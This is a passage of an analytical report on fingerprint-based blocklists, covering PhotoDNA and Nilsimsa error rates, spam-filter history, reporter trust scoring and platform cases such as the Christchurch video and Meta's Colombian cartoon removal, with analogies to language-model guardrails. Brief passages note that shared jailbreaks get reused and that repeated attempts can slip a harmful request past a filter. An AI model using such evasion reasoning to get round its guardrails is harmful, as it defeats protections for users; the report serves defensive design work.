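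A better-known figure for PhotoDNA's false-match rate is one in 50 billion. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, it appeared in 2008 as a design requirement, and Hany Farid, who helped develop PhotoDNA, later gave it as an estimate without explaining the method. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that PhotoDNA misses this target by many orders of magnitude, but they compare the target with the share of pictures that matched anything in a large set, which grows with the size of the set. Their rate per comparison at a threshold of 150 is about one in 20 billion, based on a single false match, which is too little evidence to distinguish it from one in 50 billion. At a threshold of 175, the rate is about 80 times the target.

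The requirement refers to misclassifying "an image". This target is much stricter if it applies to each picture rather than to each comparison, because a filter compares each picture with the whole store. Steinebach cites a figure of 300,000 entries for the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. For a store of that size, the growth formula and the rates measured on faces would give a false match for about one picture in 65,000 at a threshold of 150 and one in 2,000 at 175. To misclassify only one picture in 50 billion, PhotoDNA would need a false-match rate of one in 15 quadrillion per comparison.

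These projections are probably too high for a real service, because most uploads and entries are not celebrity portraits. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's own projections reach 16% of pictures at a threshold of 175, but they are for 100 million faces compared with one another, which is equivalent to a store with 100 million entries, all of them faces.

Apple's figure of one in a trillion was the chance per year that the company would wrongly flag a given account under a plan, since withdrawn, to scan customers' photographs with NeuralHash. Apple's engineers said that nobody would review an account until it had around 30 matches, so the fingerprint could be much less accurate than the whole system. The calculation is less reliable if false matches cluster, as they might in an account full of similar portraits.

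### How far the results apply to text

Hypha's *Similarity at scale* reproduces a Facebook chart that orders matching methods from exact matching, through "syntactic" methods such as PDQ and PhotoDNA, to "semantic" methods based on machine learning. For text, counting shingles is close to the syntactic methods, and embeddings are semantic.

The high catch rates for compressed and resized pictures do not carry over to reworded text. A compressed copy keeps nearly all of the original's visible content, and a photograph contains so much repeated information that PhotoDNA can recognise it from 676 grey pixels. Two threats with the same meaning, however, may share no wording. The closest equivalent to compression in text is a change of formatting or a few typing errors.

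Text matching may work better than image matching when part of an item is missing. Deleting the first sentence of a long text leaves most of its shingles unchanged, whereas cropping one edge of a picture shifts the rest of it within PhotoDNA's grid.

The false-match results apply more directly to text, because texts on the same subject resemble one another much as faces do. A rule like PDQ's quality score could also keep entries that consist mostly of stock phrases out of a text blocklist.

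Newly generated images are harder to catch because they are not copies of anything on the blocklist. An image generator can produce a different picture each time someone repeats a request, and the catch rates for altered copies do not measure how many of those pictures a filter would stop.

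## The record of spam filtering

Most of the experiments so far tested a filter once, against changes the researchers made themselves. Email offers a much longer record. Since the late 1990s, mail operators have shared fingerprints of spam, and spammers have kept altering their messages to get through.

### Counting copies and recording reports

The programmer Vipul Ved Prakash started the first well-known shared database, Vipul's Razor, in 1998. When a user reports a spam message, the network shares its fingerprint so that other users' mail programs can filter out further copies. In 2001, according to a project description reproduced on the technology site Slashdot, each report consisted of a 20-character cryptographic hash, so only identical copies matched. A reader who worked at an internet provider wrote on the site that Razor had stopped most of the company's spam for two weeks without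 flagging any valid mail.

Two similar networks followed. Pyzor began as a Python version of Razor. The Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse (DCC) took a different approach, which Prakash describes in Haskins (2005), *Interview with Vipul Ved Prakash*. Mail servers send DCC the fingerprints of the messages they handle, and DCC counts the copies of each message. The count shows whether a message is bulk mail but not whether anyone wants it. A newsletter with a million subscribers gets the same count as a scam sent to a million strangers, so recipients need a separate list of the bulk senders they welcome.

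Counting needs no human judgement and can start before anyone complains. Razor's reports include a judgement, but somebody has to receive the message and recognise it as spam first. Similarly, somebody has to see an output and recognise it as harmful before it can be added to a blocklist.

Exact fingerprints soon stopped working well. *An Open Digest-based Technique for Spam Detection* (Damiani, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues, 2004) explains that adding a few random characters to each copy defeats them and hardly affects the reader. Filters therefore needed approximate fingerprints.

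The choice of fingerprint seems to have made a large difference. Prakash told Haskins that the free version of Razor was about 90% accurate, while products from his company, Cloudmark, were at least 98% accurate with very few false positives. Both used the same reports, but the commercial products supported more kinds of fingerprint. These figures come from the vendor, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

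### The dispute over Nilsimsa

Nilsimsa is an open-source fingerprint for text. It slides a five-character window along the message, takes groups of three characters from it, and assigns each group to one of 256 counters. In the version that Damiani and colleagues proposed, each counter sets one bit of the fingerprint to 1 if the counter is high compared with the others and to 0 if it is low. As with PDQ, a small edit flips only a few bits.

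The similarity score is the number of matching bits minus 128. Identical fingerprints score 128, and two random ones score 0 on average.

Damiani and colleagues chose a threshold for a hypothetical database of a million spam fingerprints that should falsely match no more than one legitimate message in 100,000. By the growth formula, the chance of a false match in a single comparison must be at most 1 in 100 billion. If every bit were an independent coin toss, two unrelated messages would reach a score of 54 about once in 135 billion comparisons, so they chose 54, which allows 74 of the 256 bits to differ. They then tested the method on 2,500 legitimate and 2,500 spam messages and found no false matches.

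They also reported that the fingerprint withstood most alterations. The average score stayed above 54 when they added random characters amounting to 250% of the original text, replaced up to 20% of the text with synonyms, or disguised up to about 20% of the characters. Text designed to defeat the fingerprint needed to be only about 10% as long as the message. However, a second fingerprint based on a different function still matched even when the added text was twice that long, so they recommended storing several fingerprints for each message.

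Four years later, Sarafijanovic, Perez and Le Boudec repeated the test with random characters in *Improving Digest-Based Collaborative Spam Detection* (2008). Their results closely followed the original curve up to 250%. When they added slightly more, just beyond the range of the original test, the average score fell below 54 and the method began to fail.

False matches were a bigger problem. Sarafijanovic and colleagues compared 50 harmless emails with a store of 100 messages, half of them spam and half harmless. At the threshold of 54, about 2% of the pairs matched when the fingerprints left out the email headers, and about 7.5% matched when they included them. The coin-toss model predicted one match in 135 billion pairs, so even the lower rate was more than two billion times the prediction.

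These rates are per pair of messages. At 2%, a harmless email would match two of 100 stored messages on average, or 200 of 10,000.

The coin-toss model failed because some letter combinations are much more common than others, so the same counters tend to be high in most messages. In a follow-up paper, *Resolving FP-TP Conflict in Digest-Based Collaborative Spam Detection*, Sarafijanovic, Perez and Le Boudec (2008) put the average score of unrelated texts in the same language at about 30, not 0. Nilsimsa's original designer had suggested a threshold of 24, which a typical pair of unrelated messages would exceed.

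It is still unclear why Damiani and colleagues saw no false matches. Sarafijanovic and colleagues could not obtain the original code or messages, and they acknowledge that either experiment could have contained a programming error. The choice of mail may also matter, since all the legitimate messages in the first test came from a single newsgroup, while the second used a public collection in which many messages may quote one another or discuss the same topic.

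For this reason, the 2% and 7.5% figures are probably too high for a blocklist, which has no harmless entries for a harmless message to match. The test was also small. But even if the true rate were one-thousandth of 2%, a harmless message would match about 20 entries in a blocklist of a million.

### Why a stricter threshold was not enough

Raising the threshold from 54 to 90, which allows only 38 bits to differ, cut false matches almost tenfold, but Sarafijanovic and colleagues still considered the rate too high for practical use. The stricter threshold also made altered spam easier to miss. When they added random text twice as long as the original message, the average score fell below 90, although the method had originally seemed to withstand that much added text.

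No single threshold separated altered copies from unrelated mail, because their scores overlapped. Much of this overlap was not visible in the average score. Among copies with the same amount of added text, some still matched well and others hardly at all, so adding more text let more copies through without stopping detection completely.

Sarafijanovic and colleagues reduced the overlap by separately fingerprinting 60-character passages taken from random positions in each message. They scored two messages by their most similar pair of passages. Random text added at the end then produced extra passages but left most of the original ones unchanged. Even when the added text was eight times as long as the message, copies still matched with high probability, including at a threshold of 124, which allows only four bits to differ.

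Comparing passages instead of whole messages did not reduce false matches at a given threshold. Thresholds of 90 and 124 produced about as many false matches with passages as thresholds of 54 and 90 had with whole messages. One likely reason is that two messages with 20 passages each have 400 pairs of passages that could match by accident. But with passages, an operator could use a very strict threshold and still catch the altered copies.

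The follow-up paper dealt with the false matches separately. Before searching the store, the filter compared each passage of a new message with a collection of known good mail and ignored any passage that resembled it. This removed standard greetings, formatting code and similar material. The step cut matches among 800 pairs of unrelated messages from about 10% to none, while copies of the same spam still matched every time. With only 800 pairs, the true rate of false matches could still be as high as 0.46%.

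That difference matters a great deal to a filter that counts copies. In a store of 100,000 recent messages, a false-match rate of 10% gives each harmless message about 10,000 accidental matches. To avoid blocking harmless messages, the filter's limit must be clearly higher than that, so at least the first 10,000 copies of a new spam mailing would get through. At a rate of 0.46%, each harmless message has about 460 accidental matches, and Sarafijanovic and colleagues calculate that the operator could set the limit about 20 times lower. If a blocklist acts on a single match, one accidental match is enough to block a harmless message.

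Both experiments altered spam only by adding random text. Rewording changes the passages the filter compares, so the paraphrase experiments are a better guide to how well this method would handle it. The method also suits long messages better than short ones. The blackmail message in the earlier example has 61 characters, so it would supply only about one passage. If the collection of good mail included the advice that quotes this message, the filter would ignore that passage and let the real threat through. A collection of good mail helps the filter ignore stock phrases, but doesn't help it tell a harmful message from harmless text that repeats the harmful part.

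### Which spam techniques died out

How long a stored pattern remains useful depends partly on how soon senders stop using what it detects. Researchers can measure this with SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source spam filter. Much of the filter consists of rules that each look for one feature, such as a misspelling of "Viagra", so running them on old mail shows how common each feature was in a given month.

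In 2006, Calton Pu and Steve Webb sorted the features of spam messages into those that died out, those that persisted and those with a more complicated history. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the study on 169,274 spam messages from July 2003 to August 2007 and compared their results with Pu and Webb's.

| History of the feature | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
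| Died out | 48% | 51% |
| Persisted | 13% | 31% |
| Complicated or highly variable | 39% | 18% |

Irwin and Friedman suggest that all spam techniques tend towards extinction. Their figures are weak support for this, because the share of features that persisted differed far more between their study and Pu and Webb's than the share that died out. Their method also inflated the group that died out by including features that were consistently absent. The two studies used different versions of SpamAssassin, and Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own sorting method because Pu and Webb had not published theirs. The safest reading is that many techniques disappeared within a few years and a substantial minority did not.

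A later study tested more directly how spam changed after filters began to detect a technique. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six SpamAssassin releases, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The table shows how common some features were before and after SpamAssassin added a rule for them.

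| Feature | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message identifier | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Drug name in the sender's name | 1% | 8% |

The first three features nearly disappeared, and the last two became more common. Those that disappeared were mostly careless mistakes or matters of style, which a sender can fix without changing what the message offers. A drug seller has more reason to keep mentioning the drug. This doesn't explain every case, since illegal characters in subject lines were just as optional but became less common only after 2008.

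The declines also can't all be reactions to SpamAssassin. Developers write rules for techniques that are common at the time, and some of those would have fallen out of use anyway. One method of hiding words in a message's formatting code was already declining at the end of 2003, several months before the first SpamAssassin release that detected it. Other filters may have caught it earlier, or senders may have had other reasons to stop using it.

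Overall, each release's new rules matched the most features in spam from around the time of the release and fewer in later spam. Consistent with this decline, the developers removed 1,268 of the 1,743 rules they had added across the six releases, leaving 475 in the 2009 release.

Old spam did not disappear, however. In 2010, the newest release matched more features than any other in about 60% of messages, but an older release matched the most in the rest. Some senders were probably still using old software. Calais Guerra and colleagues grouped messages by which releases detected them. In one group, 11% of the total, no release caught more than a third of the messages. Most of these dated from before 2002. The researchers think an earlier version had probably caught them and that the developers then dropped the rules as the messages became rare. The group had begun to grow slightly again by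 2010, which suggests that deleting a pattern because it has become rare carries some risk.

Calais Guerra and colleagues also cite an earlier, smaller analysis by Terry Sullivan, who concluded that rapid change in spam was a myth. In 2,500 messages, one stable dimension accounted for 70% of the variation in SpamAssassin results, and another, which changed over time, accounted for 16%. Sullivan's finding is compatible with theirs if most features in a typical message are old and a few change quickly. In that case, a filter that depends on those few will become outdated much faster than spam as a whole changes.

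The longest of these studies, Wang, Irani and Pu's *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, covers 5.1 million messages. It uses a later version of the archive that Calais Guerra and colleagues used, so the two studies are not fully independent. Wang, Irani and Pu sorted the messages into ten subjects. The subject they labelled business news dominated until 2004. The leading subject then changed more often, moving through software, adult products, free offers and medical products to fake account notices by 2013. Some subjects, including business news and free offers, returned to first place after losing it.

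The form of the messages changed too. The share containing web links rose and fell several times, peaking in 2004, 2008 and 2012. Long lists of copied recipients were common from 1999 to 2004 but rare by 2011, and Wang and colleagues suggest this was because filters had begun to treat them as a sign of spam. The average number of computers a message passed through rose from two in 1998 to almost eight in 2013.

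These studies probably overstate how long a blocklist entry remains useful. A SpamAssassin rule describes a feature that thousands of different mailings may share, whereas a fingerprint usually covers only one mailing and its close variants. An embedding of a spam message might last longer than a fingerprint because it could also match new messages on the same subject. But the most common subject of spam changes over time, so embedding entries would also go through long periods with few matches.

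### Trusting the people who report

A shared database is only as reliable as the reports it receives. A spammer could report a competitor's newsletter as spam or their own messages as legitimate. Honest users also disagree about whether some mail is spam, such as newsletters they once signed up for.

Razor deals with this by scoring both reporters and fingerprints. According to Prakash's account in Haskins, each fingerprint has a confidence value from −100 (legitimate mail) to 100 (spam). The value depends on how many trusted people reported the fingerprint and how trusted they are, and users can lower it by sending a correction. The system started with a few trusted people, including Prakash, and extended trust to others who tended to agree with them. Reporters who agree with the consensus may gain trust points and those who disagree may lose them, so a spammer must correctly report a lot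 of spam before gaining influence.

Razor's exact rules were never public, but Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, described and tested a similar system in full. Each user has a trust level between 0 and 1. Being among the first to report a message that the system later confirms as spam raises it, at most once in each period:

new trust = old trust + α × (1 − old trust).

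Reporting confirmed spam as legitimate lowers it every time:

new trust = old trust − β × old trust.

Suppose α is 0.1, β is 0.9 and a user needs a trust level of 0.9 to count as trusted. A new user's level rises to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and takes 22 rewarded days to pass 0.9. One wrong report then cuts it to about 0.09, and the user needs 21 more rewarded days to pass 0.9 again.

In simulations where 15% of users were malicious, these strict settings kept every malicious user out of the trusted group and let in 78% of the honest users. When trust was easy to gain and hard to lose, with α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, every honest user got in, but 14% of the trusted group was malicious. Attackers who reported correctly most of the time could get in even with the strict settings.

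Zheleva and colleagues also tested the system on real reports from a large email provider, whose users sent about 1.5 million reports a day of spam that had got past its filter. A group of 34,803 trusted users, less than 1% of all accounts, reported 43.8% of the distinct spam fingerprints that experts had confirmed. Their average response came at least a day before that of other users for 36% of the fingerprints and was slower for only 6%.

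The 43.8% coverage is a best case because it assumes that one trusted report is enough to block a message. When the researchers required agreement between several trusted users, coverage fell considerably. They also couldn't measure how much legitimate mail the system would have blocked, since nobody had labelled the legitimate messages. Still, the experiment suggests that a report-based store may need a large number of trusted users, because smaller groups of a few thousand covered only 5% to 14% of the fingerprints.

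A system like this can also make mistakes harder to correct. Once it has wrongly marked a newsletter as spam, it gives less weight to later reports from subscribers who report the newsletter as legitimate. Zheleva and colleagues suggest penalising users only for a limited time after the system identifies a message as spam. A blocklist operator who judges reviewers by how often they agree with existing entries would face the same problem.

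### Letting fingerprints expire

Spam filters limit the size of their databases by concentrating on recent mail. Zheleva and colleagues assume that a spam mailing continues in similar form for a while and then stops, so their system compares new messages only with fingerprints from a fixed period. A longer period catches more spam but needs more storage and produces more accidental matches.

The provider in the study received reports on about 800 fingerprints a day that were clearly spam. If all were new, a store that kept everything would hold about 292,000 entries after a year, while one that kept only the last 30 days would hold at most about 24,000. If each entry had the same chance of a false match, the smaller store would produce about a twelfth as many accidental matches.

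Removing entries by age alone would also delete patterns that are still in use, and the studies of spam techniques found many of these. An operator could instead remove an entry that has gone a set time without a confirmed match. This would keep old entries that still match harmful material, but it wouldn't help with material that returns after a long break. To handle those cases, the operator could archive expired entries and restore them if similar material reappears.

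Expiry is riskier for some kinds of harm than for others. If an old spam message gets through again, a recipient loses a few seconds, and the next reports put its fingerprint back in the database. But an abusive photograph that reappears even once can seriously harm the person in it. The spam record therefore supports expiry mainly where a single miss does little harm and reports arrive quickly.

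### Matching as one signal among several

SpamAssassin treats a fingerprint match in a database such as DCC as only one piece of evidence that a message is spam. It adds points for the match to points for other evidence, such as its own rules, word statistics and lists of suspicious senders, and marks the message as spam if the total passes a threshold, usually 5.

Suppose a fingerprint match is worth 3 points, a listed sender 1.5 and an invalid date 1. A message with all three scores 5.5 and counts as spam, but a newsletter with only an accidental match scores 3 and gets through. The operator can then use a looser similarity threshold, because an accidental match blocks a legitimate message only when other evidence also wrongly suggests spam.

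Combining methods also makes evasion harder. Damiani, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues argue in a companion paper, *P2P-Based Collaborative Spam Detection and Filtering*, that a change designed to fool one kind of filter is likely to make the message more conspicuous to another. For example, adding random characters can defeat an exact fingerprint, but random characters are unusual in ordinary mail. The researchers also point out, as a weakness, that nobody has a principled way to decide how many points to give each piece of evidence.

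Some spam filters also resembled today's embedding-based blocklists. In 2005, Prakash described a Cloudmark product that represented each known message as a point in a high-dimensional space and judged new mail by the points nearest to it. The product could learn from a single example because accepting feedback only meant adding a point. The company presented this as an advantage over statistical filters.

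### How far the comparison with spam holds

Spammers have to send many copies of a message because very few recipients respond, so the first reports can protect everyone who would have received the later copies. A harmful output from a language model may occur only once. If someone asks for instructions and gets them, a fingerprint of the answer helps only if the model later writes something similar enough to match.

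Spam databases also draw on user reports, since spam reaches people who don't want it and many of them have a button for reporting it. Someone who asked a model for harmful material has no reason to report getting it. The operator has to find harmful outputs with other filters or by checking samples, so a blocklist of them is likely to grow more slowly and miss more than a spam database does.

Filters also place a burden on spammers that they don't place on everyone who misuses a model. Damiani and colleagues note that if a filter stops 95% of spam, a sender must send 20 times as many messages to reach the same audience, which once seemed likely to make spam unprofitable. A person who wants one harmful answer needs only one success, which would take 20 attempts on average if each had an independent 5% chance of getting through. That may be only a few minutes' work unless the operator limits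 attempts or closes the account.

The comparison with spam works better for prompts. People share working jailbreaks and reuse them with many different requests, so flagging one can help block later copies, much as reporting spam does. The comparison also works fairly well when someone uses a model to mass-produce scam messages or propaganda. But these messages may differ from one another more than the spam in these studies, which all dates from 2013 or earlier. Spammers then mostly varied a fixed text, while a language model can write a new message for every recipient.

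False alarms tend to be worse for a model's users than for email users. A mail filter usually moves a suspected message to a spam folder, where the recipient can still find it, but a user can't recover an answer that a guardrail has blocked. A false-alarm rate that people tolerate in email could therefore be too high for a chatbot.

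## The record of platform moderation

Social networks, file hosts and other platforms pool fingerprints much as mail operators do. They have faced two situations that the experiments did not reproduce. In one, a great many people altered and reposted the same video within a day. In the other, a harmless picture entered the store and stayed there.

### The shared databases

Entries for child abuse images get the most checking. Analysts at the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) review a picture or video at least three times before they add its fingerprint to the list that technology companies can use, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. These reviews probably slow the list's growth. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had labelled 77.1 million files but was sharing only about 12.1 million fingerprints, although some of the labelled files may not have qualified for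 the list. Platforms also contribute fingerprints to NCMEC's database. Google had contributed 2,643,419 by early 2025, according to its *Transparency Report*.

At the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, an assessor looks at every picture and a separate team checks the assessments. Staff assessed 514,831 pictures and videos in 2025, of which 317,101 were new, according to the IWF's *All-time hash data*. The other 38% were existing material that staff checked or described in more detail. Assessors can't always decide from a picture alone, because it may be a close-up or show an older teenager who could be an adult. They then depend on information about identified victims from a Home Office database.

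At GIFCT, the counter-terrorism body, the platform that finds an item adds its fingerprint to the shared list and labels it. Other members can comment on the entry, but GIFCT (2025) reports feedback on only about 2% of fingerprints. Each member decides how to treat its own matches, so a new entry does not automatically remove anything from another platform.

StopNCII takes its entries from the people in the pictures, and no one reviews the entries when they are submitted. *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (UK Safer Internet Centre, 2025) reports that the store almost doubled in a year. In late 2025, according to SWGfL, the charity behind the service, Meta said it would soon add fingerprints of intimate pictures it had removed from its own apps. Those entries will already have gone through Meta's moderation. NCMEC runs a similar service for pictures taken before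 the person in them turned 18, and in 2025 it received requests covering more than 273,000 images and videos.

| Database | Material | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC | Child abuse | 12.1 million fingerprints | End of 2025 |
| IWF | Child abuse | 3,224,085 fingerprints | End of 2025 |
| GIFCT | Terrorism and violent extremism | 2.3 million fingerprints | End of 2024 |
| StopNCII | Intimate images | 2 million images | November 2025 |

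The fingerprint counts overstate how many different pictures the databases cover. Changing a single pixel gives a file a new fingerprint in the IWF's system, as the IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* explains, so one photograph can account for many entries. GIFCT's 2.3 million fingerprints represent about 408,000 distinct items, nearly six fingerprints each. During 2024, the number of items rose by 38,000 while the number of fingerprints fell slightly, because members deleted some they no longer needed.

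The IWF's list is also about ten times as large as the 300,000-entry list used in the earlier projection for PhotoDNA. For a list of 3 million pictures, the growth formula and the false-match rates measured on faces give a false match for about one picture in 6,500 at a threshold of 150, and one in 200 at 175. As with the smaller list, the real rates are probably much lower.

None of these totals measures how much harmful material the databases stop, though NCMEC's figures on repeats come closest. In 2025 companies sent it 29.4 million images, 13.9 million of them unique, and 26.3 million videos, 7.3 million of them unique. The other 15.5 million images and 19 million videos were repeats, so a database that recognised only copies could still catch many files. However, companies that use matching tools find known files more easily than new ones, so repeats make up a larger share of reports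 than of the material in circulation.

Blocklist entries for child abuse images can stay useful far longer than spam fingerprints. One child's images have circulated for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC, an average of about 190 a day.

New images are harder to block than copies of known ones. NCMEC has classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated abuse material since 2023, and reports that offenders also use AI to turn existing abuse images into new ones. A blocklist that includes the original may still catch the new version if the two are similar enough.

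### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. According to the company's account, *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), the live broadcast had fewer than 200 views, and nobody reported it until 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook says it removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, but by then the video had about 4,000 views and somebody had posted a link to a copy on another site.

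Facebook's classifiers did not flag the broadcast. Rosen, a vice-president at the company, explains that training them requires thousands of examples and that such attacks are rare. Classifiers might also flag thousands of harmless video game streams, and reviewers could miss a real attack among them.

*Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reports that Facebook removed the original video of the Christchurch attack and stored a fingerprint of it to find similar copies. In the first 24 hours, the company blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 others after people had posted them. About 80% of the copies it found therefore never appeared on the site. The share of all copies blocked at upload was lower, because neither figure includes copies that Facebook failed to find.

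Many copies got through because they looked different from the original. A core group kept uploading versions edited to avoid detection. Many other people altered the video without trying to avoid detection, for example by filming a television or recording their computer screen, and some websites recut it. Facebook eventually found more than 800 visually distinct variants. It also began to compare soundtracks, which identified some copies whose pictures had changed too much to match. Official propaganda from groups such as Islamic State had been easier to match, according to Rosen, because news organisations don't rebroadcast it and ordinary users rarely share it.

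The number of variants explains only part of the failure. If Facebook had missed one copy of each variant before adding it to the store, about 800 copies would have got through. About 300,000 did, or some 375 per variant. Many of these must have been uploaded before the store contained the right variant, or differed too much from the nearest entry. Rosen gives no hourly figures, so it is unknown how much delay and alteration each contributed, or how quickly the catch rate improved during the day.

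Even so, new entries are especially valuable during an event like this. The 1.5 million copies average nearly 1,900 per variant, so an entry added in the first hours could stop many later uploads. A few variants probably made up most of the copies.

Facebook banned every copy of the video, including clips in news reports and posts that shared it to raise awareness. This made automatic removal simpler, because any correct match was a violation regardless of why someone had posted it. For most material, a platform can't disregard the poster's purpose so easily.

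Facebook shared the 800 variants with other platforms through GIFCT, whose database still shows how far the video spread. At the end of 2024, about 13% of GIFCT's fingerprints had a label for a particular attack, and 31% of those, or roughly 90,000, had the Christchurch label. However, one variant can have several fingerprints, and the label may also cover other material the attacker produced.

Few attacks generate nearly that many fingerprints. GIFCT members shared only about 3,000 in total for four attacks in 2024. Christchurch is therefore an unusually severe test of coverage. However, the need for stores built at short notice may be growing. GIFCT activated its emergency procedure seven times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025, according to its report *Our Impact in 2025* (2026), but it revised the procedure in between, so the counts may not be fully comparable.

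### The Colombian police cartoon

A blocklist can apply a mistaken entry as efficiently as a correct one. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the national police crest, showing three officers beating a person on the ground. In January 2022, Facebook's parent company, Meta, removed the post because it matched an entry in one of the company's matching banks, which are internal blocklists for particular kinds of material.

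The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, took up the case. Its *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains that a reviewer had mistakenly put the cartoon in a bank meant for criminal organisations. Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an item enters this kind of bank. If that rule applied to the cartoon, a second reviewer made the same mistake.

Meta's system then removed identical pictures from the platform. The post in this case was 16 months old, with three views and no user reports, so the cartoon could have done little harm there even if it had broken the rules. Some matching banks check only new uploads, but a mistaken entry in a bank that also scans existing posts can remove years of harmless material.

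Of the 215 people who appealed, 210 succeeded. Meta rejected the appeal of the user whose case reached the Board, upholding the removal under a different rule, on incitement to violence. When Meta later accepted that the cartoon had broken neither rule, the entry that caused the removals was still in the bank, despite the 210 successful appeals.

One of Meta's systems for detecting such entries alerted the company's engineers at about the time this user's post was removed. The number of removals and successful appeals had triggered the alert. When the Board raised the case a month later, nobody had reviewed or removed the entry. Meta then restored the other posts and cancelled the penalties on their users' accounts.

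The Board recommended that Meta reassess any entry with high rates of appeals and successful appeals. It also wanted a limit on how long Meta could take to remove a harmless entry once it was due for another review. It asked Meta to publish, for each content policy, how often harmless material had entered the banks by mistake.

Meta agreed to the first recommendation in part. Its reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, updated in June 2023, describes a "circuit breaker" that some teams already used and others were likely to adopt. Once an entry has had a small number of successful appeals, and these make up a reasonable share of the total, the circuit breaker suspends it until someone reviews it again. Staff can also move a harmless picture into an "ignore" bank, which prevents later removals.

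An automatic rule could suspend an entry after ten appeals if at least eight had succeeded. With a 98% success rate, the cartoon's entry would almost certainly have been suspended at the tenth appeal, long before the 215th. The rule would help less when a platform scans old posts for matches to the bank, because the scan could remove thousands of them before the first user had time to appeal.

Meta preferred to let each bank keep its own standard for time limits. For some established banks, its teams take up to 48 hours to identify entries with a high appeal rate. That would have been much better for the cartoon, but the 48 hours cover only identifying an entry for possible review, not removing it.

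GIFCT relies on its members to remove wrong entries from the shared database. A member may delete an entry after checking its own submissions or after another member disagrees with the label. It may also delete one because the meaning of the material has changed or because it no longer has the original. Deleting entries without originals reduces the number that nobody can check, but it can also remove correct entries and let old material through again.

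### Why appeals are a poor measure of accuracy

The cartoon case also shows that a low appeal rate can be misleading. Meta didn't allow the Board to publish the total number of removals, but if it was 20,000, the 215 appeals would represent about 1% of removals, even though every removal was wrong.

Dispute rates are also an unreliable measure of errors in YouTube's Content ID, which compares uploads with files that copyright owners supply and lets uploaders dispute the resulting claims. People may not notice a wrong claim, know how to dispute it or think the video is worth the trouble, or they may fear a penalty. The error rate could therefore be much higher than the dispute rate. Some people will also dispute correct claims, so the number of disputes isn't a reliable minimum for the number of errors.

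The share of appeals that succeed will usually exaggerate how many removals were wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. GIFCT's feedback may understate how many entries are wrong. The vast majority of it agrees with the entries, but members choose which entries to comment on, and a member with no objection to a match may find it easier to agree than to investigate.

To measure precision properly, an operator needs to review a random sample of all matches, including those nobody has complained about. The sample should separate matches with the store from classifier flags, since the remedies differ. It also helps to distinguish wrong matches caused by a mistaken entry from those caused by an accidental resemblance to a correct one. In its reply, Meta mentions a tool under development that would do this.

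Meta refused to publish error rates for individual banks. It argued that later steps in its system may correct a matching error, and that figures for one bank could confuse people. This is a good reason not to treat a bank's error rate as the whole platform's, but a weaker reason to withhold the figures, because in the cartoon's case the later steps restored posts one at a time without fixing the source of the errors.

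Meta says it often detects a decline in a bank's precision through user feedback, so its internal figures may share some of the weaknesses of appeal rates. Outsiders have even less information. In its 2022 primer, Ofcom lists one limit of perceptual hashing as the need to trust databases that may be hard to scrutinise.

### Matching pictures with different meanings

An ignore bank works only if a picture is harmless wherever it appears. Many pictures are harmful in one post and harmless in another, or have a close lookalike with a different message. *PIXELMOD* (Paudel, Ling and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem with false claims about the 2020 US presidential election on Twitter. Twitter had put warning labels on some posts, and the study aimed to find other posts that used the same misleading pictures.

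The researchers first had to decide which pictures to store. Of 4,267 labelled posts with pictures, only 959 had pictures directly related to false claims about the election. In some of the others, the false claim was in the text, and the picture was a popular meme or an unrelated cartoon. If they had stored the picture from every labelled post, more than three quarters of the entries would have been unsuitable, and the memes would have matched many innocent posts.

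An operator can easily make the same mistake with a text blocklist. If it stores a whole conversation because one sentence was harmful, most of the entry may be ordinary text.

A correct blocklist entry can still match harmless pictures. One misleading picture in the study had text calling the election a fraud. A search for visually similar pictures also found a news graphic projecting a win for Joe Biden. The two had close fingerprints because their layouts were similar, even though their messages were different.

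The PIXELMOD system matches pictures in two steps. It first looks for pictures with similar PDQ fingerprints, allowing up to 90 of the 256 bits to differ, compared with the usual limit of 31. If the stored picture contains text, the system then extracts the text from both pictures and discards the match unless the two texts have a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.05. This threshold is very low, but it removes most pictures whose text is unrelated to the stored picture.

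To test the system, Paudel and colleagues took 50 pictures and ran loose searches for similar ones with PDQ and pHash. The searches returned 11,825 pictures, of which 9,785 (83%) were similar in both appearance and text. The table compares several methods on this collection.

| Method | Precision | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| PDQ, up to 32 bits different | 99.2% | 79.8% |
| PDQ, up to 40 bits different | 97.5% | 83.8% |
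| Image embedding (Inception v3) | 67.9% | 87.8% |
| Embedding of the image and the text inside it (CLIP) | 88.3% | 82.8% |
| PIXELMOD | 99.0% | 97.9% |

The second check allowed a much looser threshold without the usual loss of precision. Embeddings alone did badly because they tended to match different pictures of the same subject, such as Donald Trump.

The reported catch rates are probably too high for all the methods. The collection contained only pictures that a loose PDQ or pHash search had found, so a copy that both searches missed could not lower any method's rate. This favours PIXELMOD in particular, since it uses PDQ at the same loose setting. The researchers also chose PIXELMOD's thresholds using this collection.

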